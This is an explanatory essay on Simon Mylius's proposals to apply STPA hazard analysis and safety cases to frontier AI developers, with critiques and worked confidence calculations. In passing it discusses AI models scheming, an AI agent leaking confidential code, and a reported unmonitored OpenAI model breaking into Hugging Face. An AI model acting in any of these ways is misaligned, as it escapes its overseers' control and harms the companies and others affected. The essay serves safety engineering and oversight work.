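# Simon Mylius on hazard analysis, safety cases and incident tracking for frontier AI

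## Simon Mylius and the case for safety engineering in AI

Simon Mylius is a chartered engineer who studies how AI developers find and control the dangers of their systems. He argues that the companies building the most capable AI models should adopt methods from other hazardous industries, where engineers search for hazards by a set procedure and argue in writing that each one is under control. He writes on the Future of Life Institute's page *Simon Mylius* that he previously spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage automotive applications, and he describes the methods he used there as "mature and proven, yet largely absent from frontier AI development".

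In 2025 Mylius held a Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. His main product there was the paper Mylius (2025), *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which applies a hazard analysis method to an AI agent working inside an AI company. He also co-wrote a paper on how much confidence a safety case deserves. According to the OECD's profile *Simon Mylius*, he went on to lead the AI Incident Tracker, a tool for classifying reported AI incidents, at the research group MIT FutureTech, and he sits on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Incidents. He was technical lead of the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that looks for early signs of AI systems scheming. He also started Arcola AI, a company that aims to detect emerging AI harms from several sources of data at once. He describes himself as its founder on the Future of Life Institute's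 page and as a co-founder on Manifund's page *Simon Mylius*.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Their generality makes them harder for safety engineers to analyse. A braking system has one function and fairly well-known ways to fail, while a single AI model may write software, answer medical questions and run experiments. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most risk management standards for AI also predate frontier systems and address narrow ones.

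Developers govern these models largely through safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which model capabilities trigger which protective measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

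A policy of this kind starts from what the model can do. It can work without anyone listing the ways the company's own monitors, staff and deadlines might fail to contain the model.

Developers need that list to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers borrow the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The argument is usually arranged as a tree. The top claim might be that a coding agent is safe to use inside the company. Narrower claims support it, perhaps one for each danger: the agent cannot send source code outside, the agent cannot plant a back door. Test results and other evidence sit at the bottom. A sceptical reader can challenge any part of the tree, but will find it much harder to notice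 a danger that was left out.

### The argument for a systematic search

Mylius's case for safety engineering is mostly about those missing branches. Engineers in aviation or rail use procedures that make them ask what might go wrong, rather than relying on someone to raise it in a meeting. In failure mode and effects analysis, a traditional method, an engineer takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Mylius prefers, the analyst takes each command that one part of a system gives another and asks how it could be unsafe. The system can include people and whole departments.

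AI developers were not visibly doing anything like this in 2025. Some described in their safety frameworks how they identified risks, but Mylius found only references to expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, and no systematic method for identifying hazards. He concludes that high assurance is "impossible" for any safety case built on hazards a company gathered without such a method. A developer can argue well about every hazard on its list and still have no grounds for saying the list is complete.

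The evidence for the gap comes from what companies chose to publish, and a company may do careful hazard analysis without publishing it. Mylius allows for this. He recommends a trial of STPA only where a company has no structured method already, and he asks every developer to describe or cite its method so that outsiders can judge its claims about risk.

"Impossible" also needs some care. A group of good experts might well name every danger that matters, but they would struggle to demonstrate that they had, because they would have no record of which parts of the system they had considered. Later in the same paper, Mylius says more mildly that it is "challenging" to verify the coverage of an unsystematic method. That claim is easier to defend and is enough for his purpose.

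A systematic method improves coverage but does not guarantee that nothing important is missing. The analyst asks the questions about a drawing of the system, so a contractor or data feed that is absent from the drawing never comes up. The initial list of hazards can also be incomplete. In his demonstration, Mylius takes 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumes someone has already made. If the threat modellers overlooked a hazard, the later steps have no reliable way of recovering it.

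Mylius presented STPA in a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025), as an answer to how a developer can be "very confident" that its safety case covers everything important. A systematic search justifies less confidence than that, but it leaves a record of what the analysts asked, which outsiders can check for gaps and the company can reopen when the system changes. Mylius makes this point about the record too, and argues that it would be worth having even if existing methods already found every hazard. He does not insist on STPA, and grants that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

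Other researchers share the diagnosis. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, new safety practices in frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied STPA and its underlying accident theory to the ways people could lose control of AI systems. They thank Mylius for sharing his experience with the method.

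### Greenblatt's objection

In January 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of producing "high-assurance" safety cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts. His illustrative standard for high assurance was a total chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

Greenblatt saw two main obstacles. The company would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims from its developers. Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence might leave him with about a 3% probability that a model was scheming. Getting from there to 0.25% would take a further reduction by a factor of about 13, through safeguards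 or more evidence. A company that stopped work until it had met both requirements might wait for years and lose its place among the leaders, so he expected companies to go ahead without meeting them.

Mylius does not dispute the forecast. He replies that a company that deploys a model without a high-assurance safety case still has to assess the risk somehow, and that a systematic analysis gives it better scenarios to work from than an unstructured list does. This is a fair answer, and it is consistent with Greenblatt's own view that risk analysis is often the better frame when development would continue regardless.

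But it does not address another of Greenblatt's worries. He suspected that some safety tests would go into a safety case if the results were reassuring, but would change nobody's behaviour if they were alarming. A company can treat a list of hazards the same way. In one scenario from Mylius's analysis, a security team detects an attempt to steal data but delays the shutdown because the company is racing to finish important research. Writing that scenario down in advance helps only if management then gives the team the authority to shut the system down.

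### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, work in the discipline that Mylius wants AI developers to learn from. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted away from that discipline. They start from the usual reason for writing such cases, which is that safety cases have served nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries for decades. That record supports AI safety cases only if AI developers adopt the techniques as well as the name.

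The largest difference they find is timing. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI literature concentrates on deployment. A developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, finds none, and argues that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing a propeller against bird strikes is one step among many. For an AI model, such decisions would include whether to change the training data or methods to limit what the model can contribute to a chemical or biological weapon.

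They also make more specific criticisms. In one published template, a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. Another paper implies that arguments from a company's organisation and culture matter only for low-capability systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, that a more capable system needs a safe organisation around it more, as Mylius's example of a delayed shutdown illustrates.

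They also read Greenblatt as partly agreeing with them. He had argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old complaint about "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They say a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

Some methods borrowed from safety engineering fit AI badly. Safety engineers commonly rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the harm is human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and even a negligible probability gives an unusable answer. They turn instead to a principle from British safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the responsible party stop when the cost of reducing the risk further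 would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But someone must still decide what cost is grossly disproportionate to a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and automotive practice offers little guidance on that.

The critique is based on research papers, several of which offer only sketches or templates, so it is stronger evidence about the literature than about what companies do. It also applies in part to Mylius's own work. His demonstration covers the deployment phase but not the work before it, and his pattern for building a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe to deploy. He says that engineers can begin STPA early enough to shape a design, but he has not yet shown this for a frontier model.

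### Company practice in late 2026

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, does not set out a hazard analysis method. OpenAI says there that it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks, but does not name one. It lists its sources of advice, including internal research, outside experts and government agencies, and arrives at four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Apart from the word "structured", this is close to what Mylius found in 2025. OpenAI does commit to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail, both of which are part of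 a safety case.

That summer, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The episode fits Mylius's argument fairly well. When a company bases its safeguards on estimates of a model's capability, a low estimate can leave a safeguard switched off. An analyst doesn't need such an estimate to ask what happens if nobody is monitoring when the model misbehaves. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have acted on the answer, because monitoring is expensive. The system it has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

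OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. Asking for a safety argument during training, before there is a product to release, partly does what the York authors want.

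OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, made safety cases part of the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Mylius had outside readers like these in mind when he asked developers to publish their methods. An assessor who knows how a company searched for hazards can test the safeguards against the hazards it found and look for ones it missed.

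## STPA applied to an AI company's internal agent

STPA is the method for applying a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) before anything has gone wrong. The theory's premise is that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the early 2000s as an alternative to the traditional approach of looking for the part that broke, which she thought missed many accidents in complex, software-heavy systems.

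The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut them off as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground, but unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had failed, so checking each part for failures would not have revealed the problem.

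Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on a picture of the process, called a process model. If that picture is wrong, even a competent controller can give a harmful command. "Control" has a much broader meaning here than in "AI control", a research field on safeguards that hold even if a model is trying to cause harm.

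### The four stages

In Mylius's demonstration, a company uses an AI agent for research and wants to keep confidential code from leaking. He took the scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Korbak and colleagues published in 2025.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. Mylius lists six and analyses one of them, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The others include lost research productivity, damage to the company's reputation and breaches of the law. All six are losses to the company, but he notes that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders and add losses such as harm to national security.

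The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to each loss. Mylius traces one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data to someone outside the company. Inverting it gives the safety constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company.

This wording departs from the handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe the state of the whole system without mentioning individual components, because focusing on one component early makes other causes easy to overlook. "Confidential code is available outside the company" would also cover leaks through a careless employee or a stolen laptop. Mylius's wording suits a study of the agent, but a company that mainly cares about its code should start with the broader hazard.

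In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. This example uses only a small part of the diagram, in which one team is responsible for the safeguards around the agent. The team receives reports of what the agent is doing and can shut down the deployment, which is the control action.

The third stage is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, and for the shutdown they are:

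- The team does not shut the deployment down when a leak occurs.
- The team shuts it down when no leak has occurred.
- The team shuts it down too late after an attempted leak.
- The team keeps it shut down for too long after dealing with the problem.

The analyst records which hazards each unsafe control action could lead to, without yet considering how likely the action is or whether the company already has a safeguard against it. Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of his 18 hazards, which is a good reason to examine it early. A needless shutdown doesn't leak anything, but it wastes research time, and if managers blame the team for needless shutdowns, the team will learn to wait before shutting the agent down.

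In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why the unsafe control action might happen. In Mylius's loss scenario, the team detects an attempted leak but waits for important research to finish, and the attempt succeeds. He gives four causes, none of which is a broken component. He leaves it to the company to turn them into safety requirements, so the requirements in this table are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

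| Cause in Mylius's scenario | Illustrative safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals: the company wants fast research, but its security rules call for a halt. | The shutdown rule states what evidence triggers it. A research deadline is never a reason to wait. |
| Mistaken belief: the team thinks extra monitoring is enough while the agent finishes its task. | The team may use extra monitoring instead of a shutdown only if tests have shown that it can stop a leak in time. |
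| Inadequate authority: security staff cannot enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. | The security lead on duty can shut the deployment down alone. Research leaders can argue for a restart afterwards. |
| Underestimated damage: decision-makers underrate the harm from a leak compared with the cost of delay. | Before deployment, the company estimates the cost of a leak and of a day's halt. Someone outside the research division checks both figures. |

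The requirement about authority probably matters most, since the others do little if nobody can act on them. Yet Mylius's list of the system's parts omits research leaders. He added them at the fourth stage, presumably because he knows how companies work, and a less experienced analyst might have missed them. A company should include its leaders in the diagram from the start. The analyst would then have to treat an instruction to postpone a shutdown as a control action and ask when it was unsafe.

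### Building a safety case and investigating accidents

Mylius also gives a pattern for turning the results into a safety case. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy in a stated setting, depends on a claim for each loss that the company prevents it. Each of those claims depends on preventing the hazards that could lead to the loss. The safety case then lists the control actions that prevent each hazard, the ways each action could be unsafe, and the scenarios that could make it so. The lowest level is evidence that the company has dealt with each scenario. For the late shutdown, this might be the record of a drill in which the security lead halted the agent over a research director's objections.

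The pattern makes a safety case easier to keep up to date. If the company reorganises and the security lead starts reporting to the head of research, an analyst can find that relationship in the control structure, see which scenarios depend on it, and reopen the claims above them. If the safety case said only that the company had strong shutdown procedures, the reorganisation would give nobody a reason to review it.

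Mylius says the pattern can build confidence that nothing is missing. A gap in the original list of losses or hazards would still carry over into the safety case, but a critic can use the pattern to see where to look for one.

After an accident, investigators can use a sister method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to work out why the controls did not prevent it. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, so a company that had already drawn one could start its investigation sooner. The findings, like other incident data, can also support or contradict analysts' predictions about causes.

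*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains a Google outage in these terms. A Google program reduced a service's computing quota if the service consistently underused it. In 2021 the program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told that this one was pending. The cut went through and caused a significant outage. An investigator looking only for the first error might have stopped at the wrong figure, and staff would still not have known about the next pending cut.

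### Objections to STPA

Some critics think STPA is too much process for a fast-moving company. Mylius replies that analysts can concentrate on the losses that matter most and pursue only the unsafe control actions that lead to them. He acknowledges that they still need a detailed control structure first. Building one may be the hardest part of STPA to learn. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that engineers in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail for their diagrams. A typical finished diagram at Google has only 10 to 15 boxes, though, and in one analysis four boxes were enough to reveal missing feedback.

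A related objection is that the analysis takes too much effort. Mylius answers by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months looking for reliability problems in its services. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Falzone and Treynor Sloss say later analyses took a matter of engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an even smaller exercise, which took about 50 hours and examined a programme for curating generative AI training materials. The team called its results accurate but "not exhaustive".

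These figures suggest that a trial is affordable, but they are less useful for estimating the cost of covering a whole frontier AI company. The Google figures also come from people promoting the method there. Mylius expects the cost per analysis to fall, because a company can reuse much of one analysis in the next and developers could share common components.

He also thinks language models could do some of the work, since STPA breaks the analysis into small, traceable tasks. The system doing that work would then need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. It identifies hazards including an unlogged model call and a report sent out with unresolved validation errors.

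Companies may also lack the expertise. Mylius says people can learn STPA because it is systematic, that courses and consultants are available, and that someone already working in system safety could prepare within a few weeks. Some introductory teaching covers AI in particular, such as an April 2026 webcast from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Google's experience suggests that training alone may not be enough. Only about half of those who registered for its first three-day workshop turned up, and most who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus says beginners need guidance from someone experienced. A company would do better to hire such a person for its first analysis than to send its engineers on a course.

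The last objection is that STPA is subjective. It describes what could go wrong without giving probabilities. Mylius replies that there is little data on frontier AI accidents, and that numerical methods can fail for events without precedent. This is a reasonable defence of working without numbers, but it doesn't address the possibility that two teams analysing the same company would find different hazards.

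### The evidence so far

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compared his results with a sketch by Korbak and colleagues that was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was fairly easy to find additions. No other team analysed the same system with a different method in the same amount of time, so any careful second look might have found some of the same causes. He also had no company data, so the late shutdown is only a plausible scenario for an AI company.

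Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA in general. They write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the other methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and their examples come from fields such as aviation and spaceflight. The comparisons they report are a good reason to try STPA on frontier AI, but they are not evidence that STPA has worked there.

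Researchers had adapted STPA to AI before Mylius. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) argued that existing analyses looked at data or models in isolation and overlooked hazards in how data and models interact and how companies develop them. Mylius describes the systems in its case studies as narrow, which left general-purpose agents to be explored.

Barrett and colleagues followed in December 2025 with a table of AI-related causes that analysts can use as prompts in the later stages of STPA. One entry, close to Mylius's late shutdown, is that people may recognise that they should take an AI system offline but refuse because they depend on it. Barrett and colleagues add that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be especially hard to avoid when an AI system acts much faster than the people in charge of it. They tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency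 that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They did not compare it with other methods, and say that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list.

The most informative later study is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used public documents to model a generic AI company with an internal coding agent, then applied three methods to it. With STPA, they found, as Mylius's team had, that a shutdown command could come too late, but they identified different causes. In one scenario the company's decision procedure takes too long, and in another the warning arrives late or never reaches the person who needs it. In the Mylius team's analysis, the people who receive the warning hesitate. A company that fixed only Mylius's four causes could therefore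 still shut the agent down too late.

They also used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for finding gaps in the description of a planned system. In the developers' published frameworks and the relevant regulations, they found one role with the power to expand a deployment, but nobody named as having the authority to pause or restrict one. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have assigned these powers privately. Still, this is the nearest thing to outside evidence for Mylius's concern about authority, and a developer could answer it by publishing who can order a shutdown.

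With the third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), analysts look for ways that ordinary variations in people's work can add up to danger. The researchers used it to describe how staff might grant more exceptions to the rules while the volume of AI-written code outgrows the reviewers' capacity. Each decision could be reasonable, yet all the safeguards would weaken together. An analyst applying STPA to a company's intended procedures could easily miss this, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

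They also address the question of subjectivity that Mylius leaves open in his reply. They say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, and that the methods make those judgements open to inspection without removing them. The two studies are not fully independent, since both teams thank Mylius for his help and they share an author, Sean Fillingham. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, because that would take data only a developer has.

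### A pilot inside a company

The trial of STPA that Mylius recommends covers one narrow problem and has seven steps:

1. Choose a threat of concern and assign one or two people to analyse it.
2. Give them time to learn STPA.
3. Have them interview people who know the system well and build an accurate control structure.
4. List the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
5. Review and prioritise these, and compare them with the risks the company had already identified.
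6. Assess any new risks, develop mitigations, and repeat the analysis to see whether they work.
7. Track the cost and weigh it against the number and severity of the new scenarios.

This would supply the company data that the published studies lack. In the fifth step, however, the STPA team would have months to improve on a list that others might have drawn up in an afternoon. For a fairer comparison, a company could give a second team the same time and access to staff to apply the existing method. If both teams found the late shutdown and its causes, the main reason to switch would be STPA's better records.

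No frontier AI developer appears to have published such a pilot, although one may have run it privately. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues were still urging developers to apply these methods to their internal deployments. Google is well placed to do so because it develops frontier models and its reliability engineers already use STPA. The engineers' published accounts describe analyses of Google's production software, including its cloud systems and internal networks, but not of a frontier model.

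## How much confidence a safety case deserves

A safety case usually concludes with an unqualified claim, such as that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Whoever approves the deployment also needs to know how far to trust that claim. In February 2025, Mylius and five co-authors addressed this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). They applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks and tried to calculate how much confidence it deserved. Mylius wrote the parts on how doubts affect the argument and which doubts to investigate first, and co-wrote the conclusions. His co-authors wrote the rest, including the confidence calculations and an experiment with simulated experts.

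They explain confidence by analogy with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and their past predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast. Confidence in a safety case is likewise the probability that the argument adequately supports its claim. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

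### Assurance 2.0

In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, the developer's team first builds a positive case, an argument in which each claim follows logically from the ones below it, and writes down any assumption a step needs. Evidence can rarely prove a claim outright, so the team has to judge whether it has enough weight to treat the claim as true. One way to measure its weight is by how much it changes the claim's probability. If experts already thought a claim 90% likely and a test raises that to 91%, the test has added little. Bloomfield and Rushby don't set a threshold because the right one depends on what is at stake.

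The next step is to search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the safety case if upheld. The doubt may be about whether a claim is true, whether the evidence is good, or whether good evidence actually supports the claim. Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work because they want the system to pass. The co-authors compare developers to defence lawyers, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They recommend that the team attack its own argument, then give it to colleagues who did not build it, and then to outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

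According to Mylius, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. The team can drop a defeater if it refutes it, but if the team upholds the defeater, the developer must change the system or the argument. Under this strict rule, one open question about a minor piece of evidence leaves the whole safety case incomplete, however high the confidence figures for other claims.

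In the last stage, the developer assesses the risk from each remaining doubt and decides whether to accept it. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for new kinds of cyberattack, which their example deals with by monitoring for them after release. The monitoring may miss an attack because it is new, and nobody can say how much harm an unimagined attack would cause. They suggest putting more weight on resilience in such cases, which would mean arguing that society or the company could withstand the attack.

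### Offline within seven days

The worked example expands a safety case template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. Its claim is that if someone uses the AI system for a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Detection takes up to one day, revising the safety case up to five, and the shutdown up to one.

Each of these steps has some evidence behind it, plus an assumption that the evidence is a good guide to reality. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the assumption is that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues made up the probabilities for illustration:

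| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

There is one more input, a confidence of 0.8 that the steps follow each other without delay. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine all seven. In the product method, the analyst multiplies them:

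0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

In the sum-of-doubts method, the analyst adds up the doubts, meaning the amount by which each input falls short of 1, and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5. Since the method gives a lower bound and a probability can't be negative, this counts as 0.

A confidence of 17% is too low to approve a deployment, even though none of the inputs looks terrible alone. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence overall and all seven inputs are equal. With the product method, each input must be the seventh root of 0.95, or about 0.9927. With the sum of doubts, the seven inputs share a total doubt of 0.05, so each can have a doubt of about 0.0071, which means a confidence of about 0.9929. Either way, the developer needs roughly 99.3% confidence in every input.

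A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 100 inputs, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each one. With 99% confidence in each, the product would be only 37%. Some inputs are also predictions about people, such as whether executives will switch off a profitable system within a day. Evidence that would justify even 99% confidence in that prediction is hard to imagine.

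### Why a more thorough case can score lower

The product method is exact only if the inputs are independent, meaning that learning that one is wrong gives no information about the others. The co-authors point out that this is unlikely here. The same team and budget might support all three steps, and a company that is slow to detect an attack may well be slow to respond to it. With the same seven inputs, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the doubts overlap. It is 0.6 if they overlap as much as possible, so that no other input fails unless detection fails too.

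The sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound on confidence however the doubts are related, which is the main reason to use it. Barrett and colleagues are wrong to say that it, too, assumes independence. But in this example the bound is zero, so it gives a decision-maker no new information.

Both methods also treat every input as necessary. But the developer might take two days to detect the attack and three to revise the safety case, and still meet the seven-day limit. So 0.17 is the confidence that the argument holds exactly as written, and the chance that the system would be offline in time could be higher.

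Treating every claim as necessary means that adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the score, even if the argument already relied on it as an unstated assumption. Suppose a reviewer notices that the shutdown depends on someone with the right authority being on duty, and the team adds this claim at 95%. The product falls from about 0.174 to 0.165, even though the company is no less safe and its argument has improved. A developer that used STPA to find claims for its safety case could add hundreds of them and drastically lower its score as a result.

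Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to raise the score for a more careful argument. The co-authors object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. A better remedy, which they leave to future work, is to support a claim in more than one way. For example, a developer might look for new attacks both in criminals' online discussions and in reports shared by companies' security teams. If each source had a 60% chance of revealing an attack, independently of the other, there would be an 84% chance that at least one revealed it. The developer could also aim for higher confidence in a more modest claim, such as that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage.

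People who work with safety cases are mostly sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews by Simon Diemert and colleagues with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some interviewees doubted that a single number could sum up qualitative evidence. The sample is small, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had also found, in an earlier review, that the methods sometimes gave implausible results and that their proponents usually illustrated them with examples without testing them in experiments or on past cases.

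Bloomfield and Rushby advise against relying on the absolute figure, and the co-authors agree, concluding that the numbers are useful for comparisons and "what if" questions. The seven-day example partly supports this, because a developer can see that improving detection, the weakest step, would raise the score more than revising the safety case faster. Comparing two arguments of different lengths is much riskier, since the shorter one may score higher only because its authors thought of less.

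### Which doubt to investigate first

A developer has to resolve every defeater before the safety case is complete, so the order might seem unimportant. Mylius argues that a good order can save a lot of work. If the system is already in use, it can also shorten the time that people are exposed to a flaw. His procedure starts with doubts about the argument's logic. After those come the doubts that, if upheld, would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make work on smaller doubts irrelevant. The team then ranks the remaining doubts by a score:

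score = (probability weight × probability + impact weight × impact) ÷ (effort weight × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt will be upheld. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is the team's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the work needed to settle it. Each team uses the weights to set how much each factor counts.

Mylius tries this on two doubts about the seven-day claim. One is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past. The other is that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure when they are under pressure to keep the system running, much like the security team that waits too long in his later STPA analysis. He sets all the weights to 1 and uses hypothetical inputs:

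| | Late detection | Ignored shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being upheld | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate late detection first. The impacts come from repeating the product calculation with a higher input, and Mylius rounded the results before subtracting them. The unrounded impacts are about 0.073 and 0.022, which give scores of 1.37 and 0.84, so the order doesn't change. But the example is a poor test of the formula, because late detection is more likely to be upheld, has more impact and takes less effort, so almost any reasonable formula would put it first.

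The formula's treatment of effort is mistaken, because the effort weight divides every score by the same number and so can never change the ranking. Mylius suggests that a team with few resources may be more sensitive to effort, but doubling the weight would only halve all of that team's scores. Raising effort to a power would fix this. Suppose one doubt has a combined probability and impact of 0.9 and an effort of 0.9, and another has a combined probability and impact of 0.4 and an effort of 0.5. The formula scores them 1.0 and 0.8, and the first stays ahead at any effort weight. With effort squared, the scores become 1.1 and 1.6, so the second doubt, which takes less effort to investigate, goes first.

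A less obvious problem is that probability is the chance that the doubt is upheld, while impact is the rise in confidence if it is refuted. A doubt that is certain to be upheld can never produce that rise, but the formula still counts it. Both quantities are useful, since a team wants to find real flaws early and also rule out false alarms. Multiplying impact by the chance of refutation would make more sense. In the example, this gives an expected gain of about 0.018 for late detection and 0.008 for the shutdown procedure, so the order is again the same.

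Impact also depends on Mylius's assumption that refuting a doubt makes the argument stronger than it was before anyone raised the doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, the co-authors are undecided on whether refuting a doubt should do that or only restore the original confidence.

These flaws have a limited effect because the score only ranks the doubts that remain after the earlier steps. Those steps are sensible and need no arithmetic. Mylius also says that teams should check how much the ranking depends on the weights, and that the method does not yet handle connected doubts. For example, one investigation might settle two doubts at once.

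### A panel of simulated experts

The calculations need probabilities as inputs. One established way to get them is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. The co-authors didn't have the access or time to engage human experts, so they used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They ran 50 copies and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close together.

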